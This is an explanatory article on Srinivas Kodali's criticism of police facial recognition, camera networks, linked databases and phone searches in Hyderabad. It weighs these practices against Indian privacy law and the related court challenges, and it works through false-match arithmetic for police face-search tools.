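# Srinivas Kodali on facial recognition and police surveillance in Hyderabad and India

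## Kodali's work and Hyderabad's police surveillance system

Srinivas Kodali is an Indian researcher and activist who studies how the state digitises public services and policing, and how officials use the resulting data. He works in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana and one of India's main technology hubs. The magazine Frontline, which interviewed him in 2022, described him as a researcher and "hacktivist" with the Free Software Movement of India, which campaigns for software that anyone may inspect and change. He also writes for The Wire, an Indian news site, which published his *Is it time to call India a digital dystopia* in its weekly column Terminal. Much of his evidence comes from official documents. He files requests for government documents under India's Right to Information (RTI) Act, sends legal notices and lodges complaints. In October 2021 he served Hyderabad's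 police commissioner with a notice demanding an end to street searches of mobile phones, as JURIST reported in *India city police commissioner receives legal notice over illegal mass-scale searches* (2021). He and the activist S.Q. Masood spent a couple of years collecting the RTI documents used in a complaint about voter photographs, which BOOM covered in *Voter ID data was used to build Telangana's facial recognition system*.

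Kodali's main subject in Hyderabad is the network of cameras, databases and phone apps that the police have built up since the late 2000s. He considers police use of facial recognition illegal, thinks the network burdens the poor most, and expects it to spread to the rest of India. The police say the network helps them catch criminals and is no threat to anyone else.

### Matching a face, and the legal test

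Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and compares two strings by computing a match score. A higher score means the faces are more alike. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it.

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares a live face with one stored photograph to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches for a face in a database of N photographs to find out who the person is. Both can produce false matches, where pictures of two different people score above the similarity threshold, and false non-matches, where two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so no setting eliminates both.

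In identification, the number of false matches grows with the size of the database. If comparing two strangers produces a false match with probability *f*, then a search against N strangers produces about N × *f* false matches. Mithun MK reports in *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app* that the Telangana police launched a face-search app in October 2026 that draws on more than 980,000 photographs. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is one in 100,000. An impostor would then pass a 1:1 check once in 100,000 attempts. A search in the police app for someone who is not in the database would return about ten wrong people.

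In a January 2022 demonstration, a Hyderabad official scanned a woman reporter's face, and the app offered five possible matches from the state's criminal database, three of them men, according to *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*, an Associated Press investigation (Jain, 2022). A trained officer would quickly rule out the men, but the two women are a greater worry because a wrong match of the right sex and age is much harder to spot. Street cameras make matching even harder because nobody controls the angle, lighting or distance, as Devdutta Mukhopadhyay, a lawyer with the Delhi digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, said in *Geo-mapping, CCTV cameras, AI*, ThePrint's mid-2020 report on pandemic policing. Mukhopadhyay also complained that outsiders did not know the systems' error rates.

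Indian law sets a separate test, which a perfectly accurate system could still fail. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017) the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and laid down when the state may intrude on it. Four conditions make up what lawyers call the Puttaswamy test:

- a law must authorise the intrusion;
- the intrusion must serve a legitimate aim of the state;
- it must be proportionate, meaning that the measure actually serves the aim and goes no further than the aim requires;
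- procedural safeguards must guard against abuse.

The state must meet all four conditions, so a system's usefulness cannot make up for a missing law. Kodali's objection starts with the first condition: he told ThePrint that the police need a separate statute for facial recognition and cannot rely on another Act. India still had no dedicated law on the technology in July 2026, as Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained*, an article on the Delhi police.

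### The Command and Control Centre

The physical centre of the Hyderabad system is the Telangana police's Command and Control Centre, a 20-storey tower in the wealthy Banjara Hills district. It opened in August 2022. The state's police chief, Mahender Reddy, told Jain that it cost $75 million. In *Policing in Cyberabad*, an essay for Question of Cities, Kodali compares the building to a panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can look into any cell. Cyberabad is Hyderabad's information-technology quarter.

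The system predates the tower. In 2020 officers ran it from a temporary room in the commissioner's office. ThePrint reported that during the pandemic, cameras at road junctions sent live video to the room, where software drew a red border on the screen around people who were not wearing masks or were standing too close together. Staff then alerted the nearest patrol. Srinath Reddy, an officer in the police's IT cell, insisted that this was not facial recognition because the software detected bare faces without identifying them. The distinction is fair, since detecting a face, unlike identifying it, does not require a database of known people.

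Jain, whose agency got rare access to the police operations in 2022, described a system that uses mobile-tower data to map a reported crime, switches to available cameras nearby and brings up a database of mugshots. Officers can then run facial recognition on the footage to look for known offenders in the area.

Telangana's police carry a phone app called TSCOP, which they also use to photograph people in street stops. A 2018 police press release listed the app's 54 services, and Kodali reproduced the list in *Inside Telangana's black box policing app TS-COP that got hacked*, for The News Minute. One service sends emergency calls to the nearest patrol car. Another, "Towers & Cams", maps the cell towers and cameras in an area so that officers can collect evidence faster. After a hacker broke into the app in June 2024, Kodali went through its source code and published a portion that handles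 live streaming of camera footage in *How inadequate security checks led to massive data breach* (2024). The software can therefore stream footage from street cameras to officers' phones, but the code doesn't show how many officers can open a live feed or from which cameras.

Kodali also concluded from the app's design that the police give every officer wide access and keep no record of who looks at what. If he is right, the system has a serious problem with the fourth Puttaswamy condition, because nobody can investigate misuse without a record of it. But he inferred this from code on the phone, and access logs are normally kept on the server. An audit of the police's own machines would settle the matter.

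Claims about the tower's capacity vary, and most date from before it opened. Amnesty International, citing press reports, said it could handle 600,000 cameras at once, with room for more. The Telangana government said in a 2022 tweet that the centre would process footage from 100,000 cameras in under a minute, and officials claimed that anyone who left home would pass 50 cameras before returning. The Wire carried both statements in an article republished from the American magazine Slate. ThePrint reported in 2020 that the control room could reach 20,000 cameras, covering about 250 junctions. This is the only figure for actual access, and the others are design figures or promises.

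### Counting the cameras

Published totals for the whole network range from under 300,000 cameras to over a million. The lowest is a count of police cameras alone by the Bureau of Police Research and Development, a unit of the national Ministry of Home Affairs. The News Minute, in a series on policing in Hyderabad, reported that Telangana had 61 percent of India's police cameras by that count. The highest total includes cameras that residents and businesses paid for. Several press reports give figures in between without stating a method, including Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*, from January 2022.

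| Figure | Area | What it includes | Date | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 282,000 | Telangana | Police cameras | January 2020 | Bureau of Police Research and Development |
| Over 1,000,000 | Telangana | Government, community and residential cameras | Mid-2020 | ThePrint |
| Over 600,000 | Telangana, mostly Hyderabad | Not stated | January 2022 | Context |
| Nearly 900,000 | Telangana, mostly Hyderabad | Not stated | Mid-2022 | The Wire |
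| Nearly 700,000 | Hyderabad and surroundings | Not stated | December 2022 | Jain |
| Over 1,000,000 | Telangana | Not stated | June 2024 | Kodali, in The News Minute |

The first figure of one million predates the figure of 600,000 by more than a year, so the gap between them must come largely from what each source counted. These figures therefore do not show how the number of cameras grew. The News Minute also carried an estimate of 36.52 cameras per 1,000 residents in 2021. For a city of roughly ten million people, that is about 365,000 cameras, half of what the Associated Press reported a year later.

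Kodali's argument probably depends on how many cameras stream to the control room or have built-in facial recognition, rather than on the total. A camera that streams to the control room lets police follow someone in real time, while footage stored in a shop helps them only after a crime, if they ask for it. Far fewer cameras have built-in facial recognition; the city's police commissioner, C.V. Anand, told Jain that Hyderabad had several hundred. The current Safe City project is also adding few cameras relative to the headline totals. M. Srinivas (2026) reports in *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance* that in July 2026 the project had 2,306 cameras running and 862 more being installed across four police commissionerates. Kodali's figure of "over a million" cameras may well be right, and he writes that the centre can process and store what all of them record,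 but it does not follow that a million cameras feed into it.

In 2021 Amnesty International, the Internet Freedom Foundation and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, estimated how much of two Hyderabad neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh, was covered by cameras. Local volunteers mapped every outdoor camera they could readily see. The researchers learned from police documents that the force's cameras have a resolution of at least 2 megapixels, which they took to mean a field of vision reaching at least 30 metres. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* reports that cameras covered 530,864 of 988,124 square metres in Kala Pathar, or 53.7 percent, and 513,683 of 764,208 square metres in Kishan Bagh, which the organisations published as 62.7 percent. The Kishan Bagh areas give 67.2 percent, so the published figure probably has two digits swapped.

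The study is good evidence that a person walking through either neighbourhood will pass in front of cameras most of the time. It is weaker evidence about facial recognition, because the volunteers could not tell from the street which cameras sent footage to the police, and a camera that can show a figure 30 metres away may not capture a face well enough to match. Two neighbourhoods are also too few to represent the whole city. The findings do bear on Kodali's claim in *Policing in Cyberabad* that the camera model "comes apart" in the old, poor parts of Hyderabad, where he says residents cannot afford cameras and police stop and scan people instead. Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh are both in the Old City, and more than half of each was within range of a camera.

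### Why Hyderabad came first

Kodali's account of police surveillance begins with two terrorist attacks. Two bombs killed at least 42 people in Hyderabad in August 2007, and gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008. He told The News Minute that camera use in Hyderabad rose after the bombings and that a public safety law followed in 2013. The law requires any establishment where more than 100 people gather to install cameras and give footage to a police inspector on request. After two more bombs exploded in Hyderabad that year, officials hurried to put up 5,000 cameras, according to Jain. In his Wire column, Kodali traces several national police databases to the aftermath of the Mumbai attack, including the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links police stations across India.

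The 2013 law gives the cameras some legal basis, since it covers installing them and handing over footage. According to The News Minute, the law does not deal with searching that footage for faces.

Terrorism alone cannot explain why Hyderabad moved ahead of Mumbai, which suffered the worse attack in 2008. Kodali offers several other reasons, with uneven support. One is money. He writes in *Policing in Cyberabad* that Hyderabad attracted all the initial Home Ministry grants for experiments in policing, but he cites no sums or grant documents. ThePrint reported in 2020 that the state was using its cameras in a ministry pilot project to digitise, geotag and verify records of criminals. This confirms a link with the ministry, but not that other cities received none of the initial grants.

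Another reason is the local software industry. Kodali told Slate, in the article that The Wire republished, that the state government helped Hyderabad's firms gain experience around the time of the Y2K bug and committed to buying whatever they developed. Now that they make facial recognition and blockchain products, he said, the government buys those too and tests them on citizens. This account of official motives is an inference, and it fits some purchases better than others. Kodali himself writes in *Policing in Cyberabad* that the police imported their facial recognition systems from Japan.

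He also argues that the police modelled their all-round profiles of people on Estonia's police databases, their stop-and-scan searches on New York's stop-and-frisk, and their unstaffed junctions with number-plate readers on London's. Reporting by The News Minute gives some support to the Estonian and New York claims. It reported that the command centre was first inspired by the New York police headquarters at 1 Police Plaza, and that Telangana had an agreement with Estonia to adapt X-Road, a platform through which government departments exchange data. Estonia runs X-Road under European data protection law, and India had no equivalent law when Telangana made the agreement.

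Kodali and the police give similar accounts of the economic motive for Hyderabad's surveillance, though Kodali is critical of it. He writes that the surveillance exists to keep conditions calm for global investors. Anand told Jain that companies look first at law and order when deciding where to invest, and boasted that the spending on surveillance had helped bring in Apple and Microsoft.

### The police case and Kodali's three claims

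Anand, who has since become the state's police chief, has made the fullest case for the system. "If we need to control crime, we need to have surveillance," he told Jain. He said that street thefts of jewellery fell from 1,033 a year to fewer than 50 after the cameras and other technology arrived. On privacy, he told reporters in January 2022 that the police were not entering homes to take pictures and used the technology only on criminals and suspected criminals, Context reported. The force also says it deletes photographs of traffic and mask offenders once the courts no longer need them. The state government has promised that the centre will help coordinate relief in natural disasters.

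The assurance about criminals describes the purpose of a search but leaves out how it works. To find a wanted man in a crowd, the software has to compare every face the camera picks up with the database, so everyone in the street is searched even if the police are looking for only one person.

Kodali responds that cameras record crimes but do not prevent them. Neither side has proved its case. The fall in jewellery thefts is too large to dismiss, but Anand gave no years for the two figures, made no comparison with a city that installed fewer cameras, and attributed the fall to several technologies introduced together. Patrols, gold prices and the way stations register complaints could also have contributed. Kodali offers no crime data. Critics told Context that there is little evidence that facial recognition reduces crime, which is more defensible than saying that cameras prevent none.

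His second claim is that surveillance has made protest in Hyderabad nearly impossible, because people can no longer gather or travel in numbers without the police seeing and stopping them. ARTICLE 19's director, Quinn McKew, expressed a milder form of this worry in Amnesty International's *India*, the statement announcing the mapping results, when she warned of chilling effects on expression and assembly. There is now direct evidence that the police intend to use facial recognition at demonstrations. According to Farooq (2026), in *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*, the city's commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, announced in August 2026 mobile command vehicles that will count crowds and identify offenders by their faces, and he named rallies, religious processions and protests as places to use them. The announcement is also evidence against the literal claim, since Sajjanar clearly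 expects protests to continue. Nobody has measured how many people stay at home because of the cameras, and police can break up a march without cameras by refusing permission or detaining its organisers.

Cameras can fail to stop thieves and still stop protesters. A thief needs only a few seconds and can cover his face, while a protest needs many people to travel to a known place and stay there, and many of them have jobs or passport applications to lose. Kodali does not spell this out, but his argument depends on an explanation like this one.

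Kodali's third claim is a prediction that Hyderabad's surveillance would spread across India. He told Slate in 2022 that the city was running experiments "so that the Indian Home Ministry can implement it across the country", and he ended *Policing in Cyberabad* by asking how soon other cities would get their own panopticons. This kind of surveillance has spread. The National Crime Records Bureau, which comes under the Home Ministry, was already planning a nationwide facial recognition system. Inzamam and Kar (2026) reported in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* that police at the Delhi protests of summer 2026 parked a van that matched faces in the crowd against their databases in real time.

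It is much less clear whether Hyderabad served as the trial run. Police elsewhere were buying the technology independently. The Japanese company NEC reportedly supplied facial recognition to the police in Surat, in the western state of Gujarat, as early as 2015, and according to Amnesty International, another vendor, Staqu, has sold it to forces in at least eight states. The best support for Kodali's version is the Home Ministry's 2020 pilot, in which the ministry tried out police technology in Telangana, but the pilot does not show that the ministry later used the lessons in Delhi or elsewhere.

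## Photographing people on the street for facial recognition

In May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19, two police officers in Hyderabad stopped S.Q. Masood, the activist who later gathered the voter-photograph documents with Kodali. He was riding his scooter home through Shahran, a mostly Muslim neighbourhood, with his father-in-law behind him. The officers told both men to take off their masks and did not answer when Masood asked why. They then used a tablet to photograph the men, the scooter and its number plate. Masood said in The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition* that around a dozen officers were stopping other riders along the same road for the same purpose.

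Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, dates the stop to May 2019. This must be a mistake, since The Wire and The Record both give 2021, and the stop involved removing masks, which people would not have been wearing in 2019.

### What happens to the photograph

The tablet ran TSCOP, the Telangana police app, which has included facial recognition since 2018. The app runs an identification (1:N) search, comparing the new photograph with those in CCTNS, the national police records database. CCTNS holds pictures of arrested, convicted and wanted people, and of missing people, including children.

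If the software finds a match, officers can look up the person's record and hold them for questioning. Masood said in South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023) that the police themselves had described making random checks, detaining suspects for questioning and later releasing them. He considers this illegal even when the match is correct, because someone out on bail is free to move around the city.

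The police say they delete a picture if the software finds no match. MediaNama, a technology policy news site, attributes this assurance to a Hyderabad police official in 2021 and says the people photographed cannot check it. The promise also does not cover people the software matches wrongly. Kodali told South First that police photograph everyone at protests and make arrests three to six months later, but he named no case. If he is right, officers are keeping pictures of people they had no grounds to arrest at the time.

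### Masood's petition

Masood sent the police commissioner a legal notice the same month and received no reply. In December 2021 he petitioned the Telangana High Court to prohibit the state from using facial recognition for any purpose, and to suspend its use until the court decided the case. The Internet Freedom Foundation helped draft the petition, as it reported in *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*. Jauhar and Vipra (2022) called the petition India's first constitutional challenge to the technology.

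Masood bases the petition on the right to privacy and the constitutional guarantee of equality. He says the technology violates the guarantee of equality because its errors disproportionately affect marginalised communities. He had to rely partly on news reports because the authorities had rejected RTI requests for details of the system.

On 3 January 2022, a bench led by the chief justice called on the state and the police to respond. C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, eventually filed an affidavit defending the technology. The case was still pending in January 2023, when South First reported on the affidavit. More than five years after the stop, there still appears to be no judgment on its legality.

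### Whether any law allows it

The first condition of the Puttaswamy test is that a law must authorise the intrusion. To meet it, Anand's affidavit relies on three existing laws, a practice Kodali objects to. None of the three was written for facial recognition.

One is section 149 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires the police to prevent cognisable offences, for which they can arrest without a warrant. (A new code replaced this one in 2024 and kept the duty.) The section does not mention photographs or databases. If a general duty to prevent crime were enough authority, almost any police intrusion would meet the first condition.

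The more specific law in force in May 2021 was the Identification of Prisoners Act 1920. It let police photograph people convicted of crimes punishable by a year's rigorous imprisonment and people arrested for such crimes, among others, according to *Does India's Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 impinge on the privacy* (2022), a note by the law firm Majmudar & Partners. Amnesty International argues in *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* that the Act did not permit police to photograph anyone who had not been arrested or convicted. By Masood's account, the officers did not accuse him of anything, so the Act gives no support for taking his picture.

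The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 replaced the 1920 Act and widened both the group of people and the kinds of data that police may collect. It came into force in August 2022, too late to authorise Masood's photograph. Its reach matters for later stops, and Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, a challenge to police surveillance in Delhi, sets out whom it covers:

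- people convicted of an offence or arrested for one;
- people whom a court has ordered to give security for good behaviour;
- people held under preventive detention laws.

Rahim's list omits section 5 of the Act, which allows a magistrate to order any person to give "measurements", including photographs, if this would help an investigation. The Act therefore does not cover a passer-by whom the police have not arrested unless a magistrate has made such an order.

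Kodali also argues that police must show a warrant if they want to stop someone and take a photograph. "Consent here is a warrant," he told South First. This is too broad as a general rule, because police can arrest a suspect for a serious offence without a warrant and then take a photograph under the 2022 Act. For someone who is not under arrest, however, the magistrate's order is close to what he describes. He also complained that police can obtain warrants easily, so requiring one might give little protection in practice.

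*Under the Thumb*, a report on police biometrics in The Caravan magazine, treats the 2022 Act as the legal basis the government needed for its data collection. This is compatible with Kodali's claim that no law covers the street stops. The Act authorises police to build a database of people who have been through the criminal justice system. Photographing a stranger and searching for their face in that database is a separate intrusion, which the Act does not provide for. Kodali made that claim in 2020, but after the Act took effect he told South First that there were still "no rules about this".

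The Supreme Court may still strike down the Act. It declined to take up one challenge, brought by the Internet Freedom Foundation and another group, as Biometric Update reported in *Indian Supreme Court turns away challenges to prisoner biometrics, EC Aadhaar collection*. But Rahim lists two others as pending before the court in July 2026.

Anand's affidavit also cites *Sadhan Haldar*, in which the Delhi High Court accepted facial recognition as a way to trace missing children. That is a much narrower purpose than checking adults at the roadside, and the ruling is a court judgment rather than a statute.

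On the first condition, then, Kodali has the better of the argument.

### Aim, proportionality and safeguards

The police can easily meet the condition of a legitimate aim, since preventing crime and finding missing people both qualify. According to the affidavit, Covid rules also required street checks in 2021, but that does not adequately explain ordering a man to take off his mask.

The police have a harder time showing that the scans are proportionate. Masood argues in his petition that the state must show that its use of the technology is targeted and narrow, with reasonable cause each time. The police reply in their affidavit that officers scan only people moving about in suspicious circumstances or likely to be involved in a crime. But they also claim a power to make regular checks to keep order, and MediaNama found no explanation in the affidavit of how officers decide who is suspicious.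 A dozen officers pulling over one rider after another does not look like a series of stops based on individual suspicion. Masood is the main witness to that scene, though Amnesty International refers to videos from the same month that appear to show Hyderabad police telling people to unmask for a tablet camera.

The police could strengthen their case by publishing how many people they scan and how many of those are wanted. Without these numbers, a court cannot weigh the benefit of the stops against the intrusion.

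The affidavit says that only authorised officers can use the system and that it automatically records each use and the officer responsible. This contradicts Kodali's inference from the TSCOP code that the police keep no record of who looks at what. A sworn statement about the server is better evidence than code from the phone, but no outsider has checked the logs. The logs would also do little to help someone like Masood, who could not find out whether the police still had his picture.

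Data protection law does not fill the gap. When Masood sued, India had no general data protection statute, and Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation warned in Context that the planned one would exempt the government. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, largely does so. Section 17 lifts most of the Act's duties when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The organisation then does not have to notify people, get their consent, or let them see, correct or erase their data, though it must still keep the data secure. The central government can also exempt entire state agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

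### Who gets stopped

Besides objecting to the missing law, Kodali told South First that the stops fall mostly on poor people, Muslims, Christians and Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy). He called the stops "a very inhumane discriminatory exercise". He said, for example, that police who stop a car may scan the driver but will not bother the owner in the back seat.

Limited evidence supports Kodali's claim. Masood's stop took place in a mostly Muslim area. The Record reports that Hyderabad police have a history of midnight searches in low-income neighbourhoods where Muslims and immigrants live. MediaNama reported in 2021 that officers were frisking strangers in places they regarded as crime hotspots. None of these reports breaks down stops by religion, caste or income, and neither Kodali nor the police provide such figures. The evidence about Muslims and poor people is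 specific to Hyderabad, but the only evidence about Dalits and Christians is Kodali's statement.

A proper test would compare the people police scan with the people who use the same streets at the same hours. It would also compare neighbourhoods, because officers could pick riders at random in Shahran and still scan mostly Muslims. The bias would then lie in where commanders send patrols.

If police have arrested members of one community more often, the CCTNS database will hold more of their faces. Someone from that community would then probably have more lookalikes in the database and a higher risk of a wrong match. Masood told Context that he feared this as a Muslim who works with groups the police often target.

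There is less support for the claim that the software itself is worse at recognising Indian faces. South First cites a Georgetown Law School study, based on documents from more than 100 American police departments, which found that facial recognition disproportionately affected African Americans. Kodali thinks the same could happen to ethnic groups in India. Sidharth Sreekumar, a product manager at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told South First that police were buying Western algorithms trained on white people. That seems to conflict with Kodali's statement that Hyderabad's systems came from Japan. Error rates by group for the system the police use would settle the question.

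### Anand's denial and the 2026 app

On 20 December 2022 Jain published the interview in which Anand said that several hundred of the city's cameras had facial recognition built in. The next day, Anand told reporters at his annual press conference, "We don't use FRS [facial recognition system] as it amounts to human rights violation." Less than two weeks later, South First reported on his affidavit to the High Court, which defended the police's use of such a system as legal.

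Anand's remark was false if read as a plain statement that the police do not use facial recognition. The affidavit says that officers can compare camera footage with the facial recognition database in specific cases. Anand may have meant that the police do not track the whole population by face. The affidavit makes that narrower claim, saying that the system has no mechanism for mass tracking and is separate from the camera network. But since officers can compare the footage with the database, the separation is a matter of police practice, which the police can change.

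In October 2026 Anand, by then the state's police chief, launched the face-search app with its 980,000 photographs. The police told Mithun MK that it returns a match in about 15 seconds. They describe it as a quick way to identify suspects, missing people and the dead. The officer scans one person in the street and the app searches nearly a million faces in the database, so the Telugu daily Andhrajyothy (2026) was wrong to say in its headline that police could pick out one criminal among a million people in 15 seconds.

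That difference matters for errors. Assume, purely for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, ten times less often than in the earlier example. An officer scans an innocent person who is not in the database. The expected number of false matches is 980,000 × 0.000001, or about one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

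1 − (1 − 0.000001)^980,000 ≈ 0.62, or 62 percent.

At that rate, about 620 of every 1,000 innocent people scanned would get at least one wrong match. To lower the chance of a wrong match to 1 percent per scan, the software would have to wrongly match two strangers only about once in 100 million comparisons.

An app that flagged most innocent people would be useless to the police, so they have presumably set a stricter threshold or expect officers to dismiss most of the suggested faces by eye. With a stricter threshold, the app misses more wanted people. If officers decide by eye, someone's liberty can depend on a quick roadside comparison of two similar faces. The police could show which approach they use by publishing the threshold and the measured error rate.

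### The Jantar Mantar cases

The Supreme Court may answer the legal question before the Telangana High Court does, and its ruling would bind every state. The Supreme Court cases concern Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi where student and youth groups led by the Cockroach Janta Party began a sit-in around 20 June 2026. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), says the crowd peaked at 10,000.

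Rahim's petition says that officers fed live video into a facial recognition vehicle called Ikshana and wore smart glasses that could match faces. The police told the press that they had also put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. Rahim argues that no statute allows any of this at a peaceful assembly, and he wants the court to stop it until Parliament passes one. He also cites the Delhi Police's reply to a 2022 Right to Information request. The police said they generally restricted facial recognition to missing people, heinous crimes and dead bodies, and treated a similarity score of 80 percent as a match. How often two strangers reach that score depends on the software and the size of the database, so the score does not mean that a match has an 80 percent chance of being right.

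The court agreed on 13 August to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones, according to The Siasat Daily's *SC to hear plea over facial recognition at Jantar Mantar protest* (2026). Aishe Ghosh filed one of the earlier petitions, according to CarbonCopy's *SC to Examine Delhi Police's Use of Facial Recognition Tech During Protests* (2026).

The Delhi Police answered in an affidavit on 18 August that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police denied indiscriminate surveillance and said the system does not build profiles of everyone present. Even on this account, the software had to scan everyone else's face too, as it does in Hyderabad. The police also told the court that the system holds details of people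 accused of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here need not mean a conviction.

Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, had described the operation somewhat differently on 3 August. When a lawyer for the other side complained that the government had identified all the protesters through facial recognition, Mehta replied that it had also used social media and "other things", according to LiveLaw (2026). That sounds like a wider effort than a search for known offenders, though a brief exchange in court is weak evidence of what the police did. On 18 August he said that facial recognition picked up only "hardened criminals" and that officers verified a match before acting on it. Chief Justice Surya Kant suggested at the hearing that a committee could give its opinion before the court examined the matter, LiveLaw reported.

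The court set up a five-member committee under a retired judge, Subhash Reddy, in an order published on 20 August. Its main task is to investigate violence at the protests, and the court asked for an early interim report on the alleged use of force by police and the molestation of women protesters, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Forms 5-Member Committee Led By Ex-SC Judge Subhash Reddy* (2026). The court had not ruled on facial recognition by then and appears not to have done so since.

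## Phone searches, location data and the death of Khadeer Khan

A facial recognition match gives an officer a name, but the officer needs records to learn more about the person. The Telangana police have spent the past decade linking their records with those of other departments. Kodali objects to how officers use these records, and his main example is the death of Khadeer Khan, a labourer, in February 2023.

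### The Integrated Information Hub

In 2016 the Hyderabad police invited bids for a database called the Integrated Information Hub. FactorDaily, a technology news site, read the tender and reported that the police wanted a profile of every resident, suspect or not. Each profile would include the person's address, date of birth, phone numbers, driving licence number, voter card number and number in Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, along with the names of their parents and spouse.

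The identity numbers let the software join records even when two departments spell a name differently. If both hold the same Aadhaar number, the software can use the number from one department to search the other's database and add the result to the profile. Where records share no number, the software compares names, relatives and addresses to estimate whether they describe the same person.

By February 2017 the design listed 109.4 million records, according to The Wire's *Hyderabad's 'Smart Policing' Project Is Simply Mass Surveillance in Disguise*. They came from police files, voter rolls, ration cards, mobile phone records and a household survey, among other sources. Some covered other states, which helps explain why the total is about three times Telangana's population. The designers also expected to add bank transactions, passports and house rentals.

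Officials later said that the project had moved to the state's information technology department and that access was highly restricted. G.T. Venkateswara Rao, who ran the state's online services, told Deccan Herald that the merged data was meant to help poor people who were missing out on benefits. The police seem to have kept their access after the move. When Kodali read the TSCOP code in 2024, he found that the app could access the state's voter, Aadhaar, licence, ration card and phone data.

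The state's IT secretary said in 2019 that the successor system, Samagram, could produce a named person's "entire digital footprint" in seconds with about 96 percent accuracy, The News Minute reported. He did not define accuracy. If he meant that 4 percent of profiles are wrong, about 1.4 million of the state's 35 million people would have wrong profiles.

Samagram also supplies some of the best evidence for Kodali's claim that Telangana served as a trial run for the rest of India. The Reporters' Collective (2020) published an email in which a state official offered the approach to the national government. The email does not prove that the national government adopted it, and it was about linked records rather than cameras.

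### Mapping people with police records

On 18 January 2018, police across Telangana began visiting people with criminal records, photographing them and recording the coordinates of their homes. V. Satyanarayana, then a deputy commissioner in Hyderabad, told The Hindu after one visit that even a constable from a distant district could now find the house with TSCOP. Officers in Karimnagar also recorded relatives, Facebook accounts, Aadhaar numbers and workplaces, according to another report in The Hindu.

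The News Minute's *Geo-tagging of 'criminals' in Telangana* estimated that the survey covered about 218,000 people. Kodali calls them ex-convicts, but many had only been accused of crimes. The count in Satyanarayana's zone was 10,240 "offenders", whom The Hindu defined as people accused of involvement in crimes. Deccan Chronicle's *Telengana* reported that a 23-year-old student, whom a court had acquitted of a bike theft years earlier, killed himself a day after the survey began. The News Minute gave his age as 22 and described a different theft case.

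Critics warned at the time that the police would suspect everyone on the list first whenever a crime occurred. Satyanarayana replied that his zone had as many as 900 unserved non-bailable warrants and that the survey was "aggressive updating". Unserved warrants do not explain a survey of 218,000, though they are a good reason to look for the people named in them.

In a 2023 column for The Wire, Kodali writes that an algorithm in TSCOP randomly picks which of these homes a beat officer visits each day. He also says that after a crime the police would look for the nearest person with a record and torture a confession out of them. The police's list of TSCOP services in The News Minute confirms that the app uses GPS to list past offenders and manages periodic checks on them. Kodali's account is the only source for the random selection and the violence. Random visits would at least spread the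 burden evenly. The practice he describes after a crime is more dangerous because it treats living near the scene as grounds for suspicion.

The police have since begun to list people who are not accused of any crime. One Hyderabad commissionerate has collected details of 63,000 domestic workers, saying it wants to prevent crimes by them, according to The News Minute's *Hyderabad Malkajgiri police collect data on 63,000 domestic workers, deny privacy concerns*.

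### Call records and phone locations

Call data records show which numbers a phone contacted, when, for how long and through which cell tower, so they also give the phone's approximate location. Kodali writes that any Telangana officer can use TSCOP to locate anyone by phone number without a warrant.

The documented uses are narrower. ThePrint reported that in 2020 the Hyderabad police tracked call records and phone locations to find the contacts of Covid patients. The TSCOP list includes a map of cell towers and C-DAT, which the police say uses a phone number to profile repeat offenders' work and family. Neither entry mentions access to a phone's current location. Phone companies' records of police requests would show how many officers obtain locations and on whose authority.

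Kodali's statement that police need a warrant for call records is also open to dispute. Under section 91 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, in force until 2024, the head of a police station could issue a written order for documents needed in an investigation, without a judge's approval.

### The phone searches of October 2021

In October 2021, during a drive against cannabis, Hyderabad police stopped pedestrians, motorcyclists and autorickshaw drivers, asked them to unlock their phones and searched their messages, including WhatsApp chats, for words such as "ganja" (cannabis) and "stuff". A Hyderabad newspaper filmed the searches, and Kodali relied on the video in a legal notice he sent the police commissioner that month. The Internet Freedom Foundation helped him draft the notice.

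Kodali argued that the Code of Criminal Procedure gives officers no power to stop people at random and have them unlock their phones. He cited *Virendra Khanna v. State of Karnataka*, in which the Karnataka High Court required a judicial warrant for a phone search unless the police had an investigation under way and documented reasons for the search. The Hyderabad officers had neither, he said, and were conducting "a roving and fishing inquiry with no legal basis", JURIST reported. He added that the places they chose showed they were targeting poor and marginalised people. He demanded that the police end the searches, disclose any warrants or departmental orders authorising them, and discipline the officers under the Hyderabad Police Act.

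A court in Telangana can follow a ruling from Karnataka but does not have to. The reasoning still suits Kodali's case, because Khanna was an accused in a drugs investigation, and someone stopped at random has a stronger claim to be left alone than he did.

The police answered that people were "cooperating" and that "no one is complaining". Gajarao Bhupal, a deputy commissioner, said people could refuse to hand over their phones, but "we will then have to see what legal provisions apply", according to The Wire. Bhupal named no law that allowed the searches, so the police defence depends on consent, but a person who hears that warning from an officer at the roadside is not meaningfully free to refuse.

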